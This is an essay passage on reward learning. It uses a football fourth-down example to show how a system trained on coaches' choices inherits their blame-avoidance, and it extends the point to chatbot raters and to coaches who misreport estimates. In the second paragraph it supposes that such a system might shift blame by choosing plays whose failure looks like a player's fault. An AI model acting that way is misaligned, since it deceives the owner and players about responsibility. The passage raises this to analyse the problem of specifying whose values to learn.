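Imagine that a team's owner buys a system to recommend plays, and that its developers trained it on thousands of coaches' decisions. Say that coaches treat a loss after a failed attempt as worse than an ordinary loss by 0.2 of the value of a win. On Romer's fourth and 1, going for it raises the chance of winning by 0.024, but 19.1 percent of the time the team fails and then loses. To the coach, going for it is worth

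0.024 − 0.2 × 0.191 = −0.014 wins,

so he punts. A system that has inferred his aims correctly will punt too, and the team will give up 2.4 percentage points each time to protect the system from being blamed, though nobody was going to fire it.

Better inference wouldn't fix this. A system that treats punts as random slips might discard a few of them as errors, but one with a perfect model of the coach would adopt all his caution. It might even avoid blame more skilfully than he does, such as by preferring plays whose failure looks like a player's fault. The method that Horter and colleagues propose wouldn't reliably catch the problem either, because it is designed to detect faulty reasoning and the coach's reasoning is sound. The underlying gap, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge, is that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

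Chatbot training has a similar conflict. The company wants raters to pick the answers that are best for users, but a rater who is paid per comparison may prefer answers that are quick to check. The reward model will then score those answers higher, as if users preferred them. Asking the rater to reconsider wouldn't help, because the choice served the rater's own interests.

An assistant that works for the coach is a harder case. The coach has an interest in keeping his job, and most people would expect his adviser to take that into account. But the owner pays him to win, and might reasonably object to a tool that helps him put job security ahead of winning.

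If the owner had his own system, he could tell it directly to maximise the chance of winning. The system would still need the coach, who knows which lineman is hurt and how the defence has been playing. It could ask him only for the chance that the play will work and do the rest of the calculation itself. But a coach who wants to punt, and who knows how the system will use his answer, can get his way by giving a low estimate, such as 35 percent. Few coaches keep their jobs for the several seasons the owner would need to check their estimates against results.
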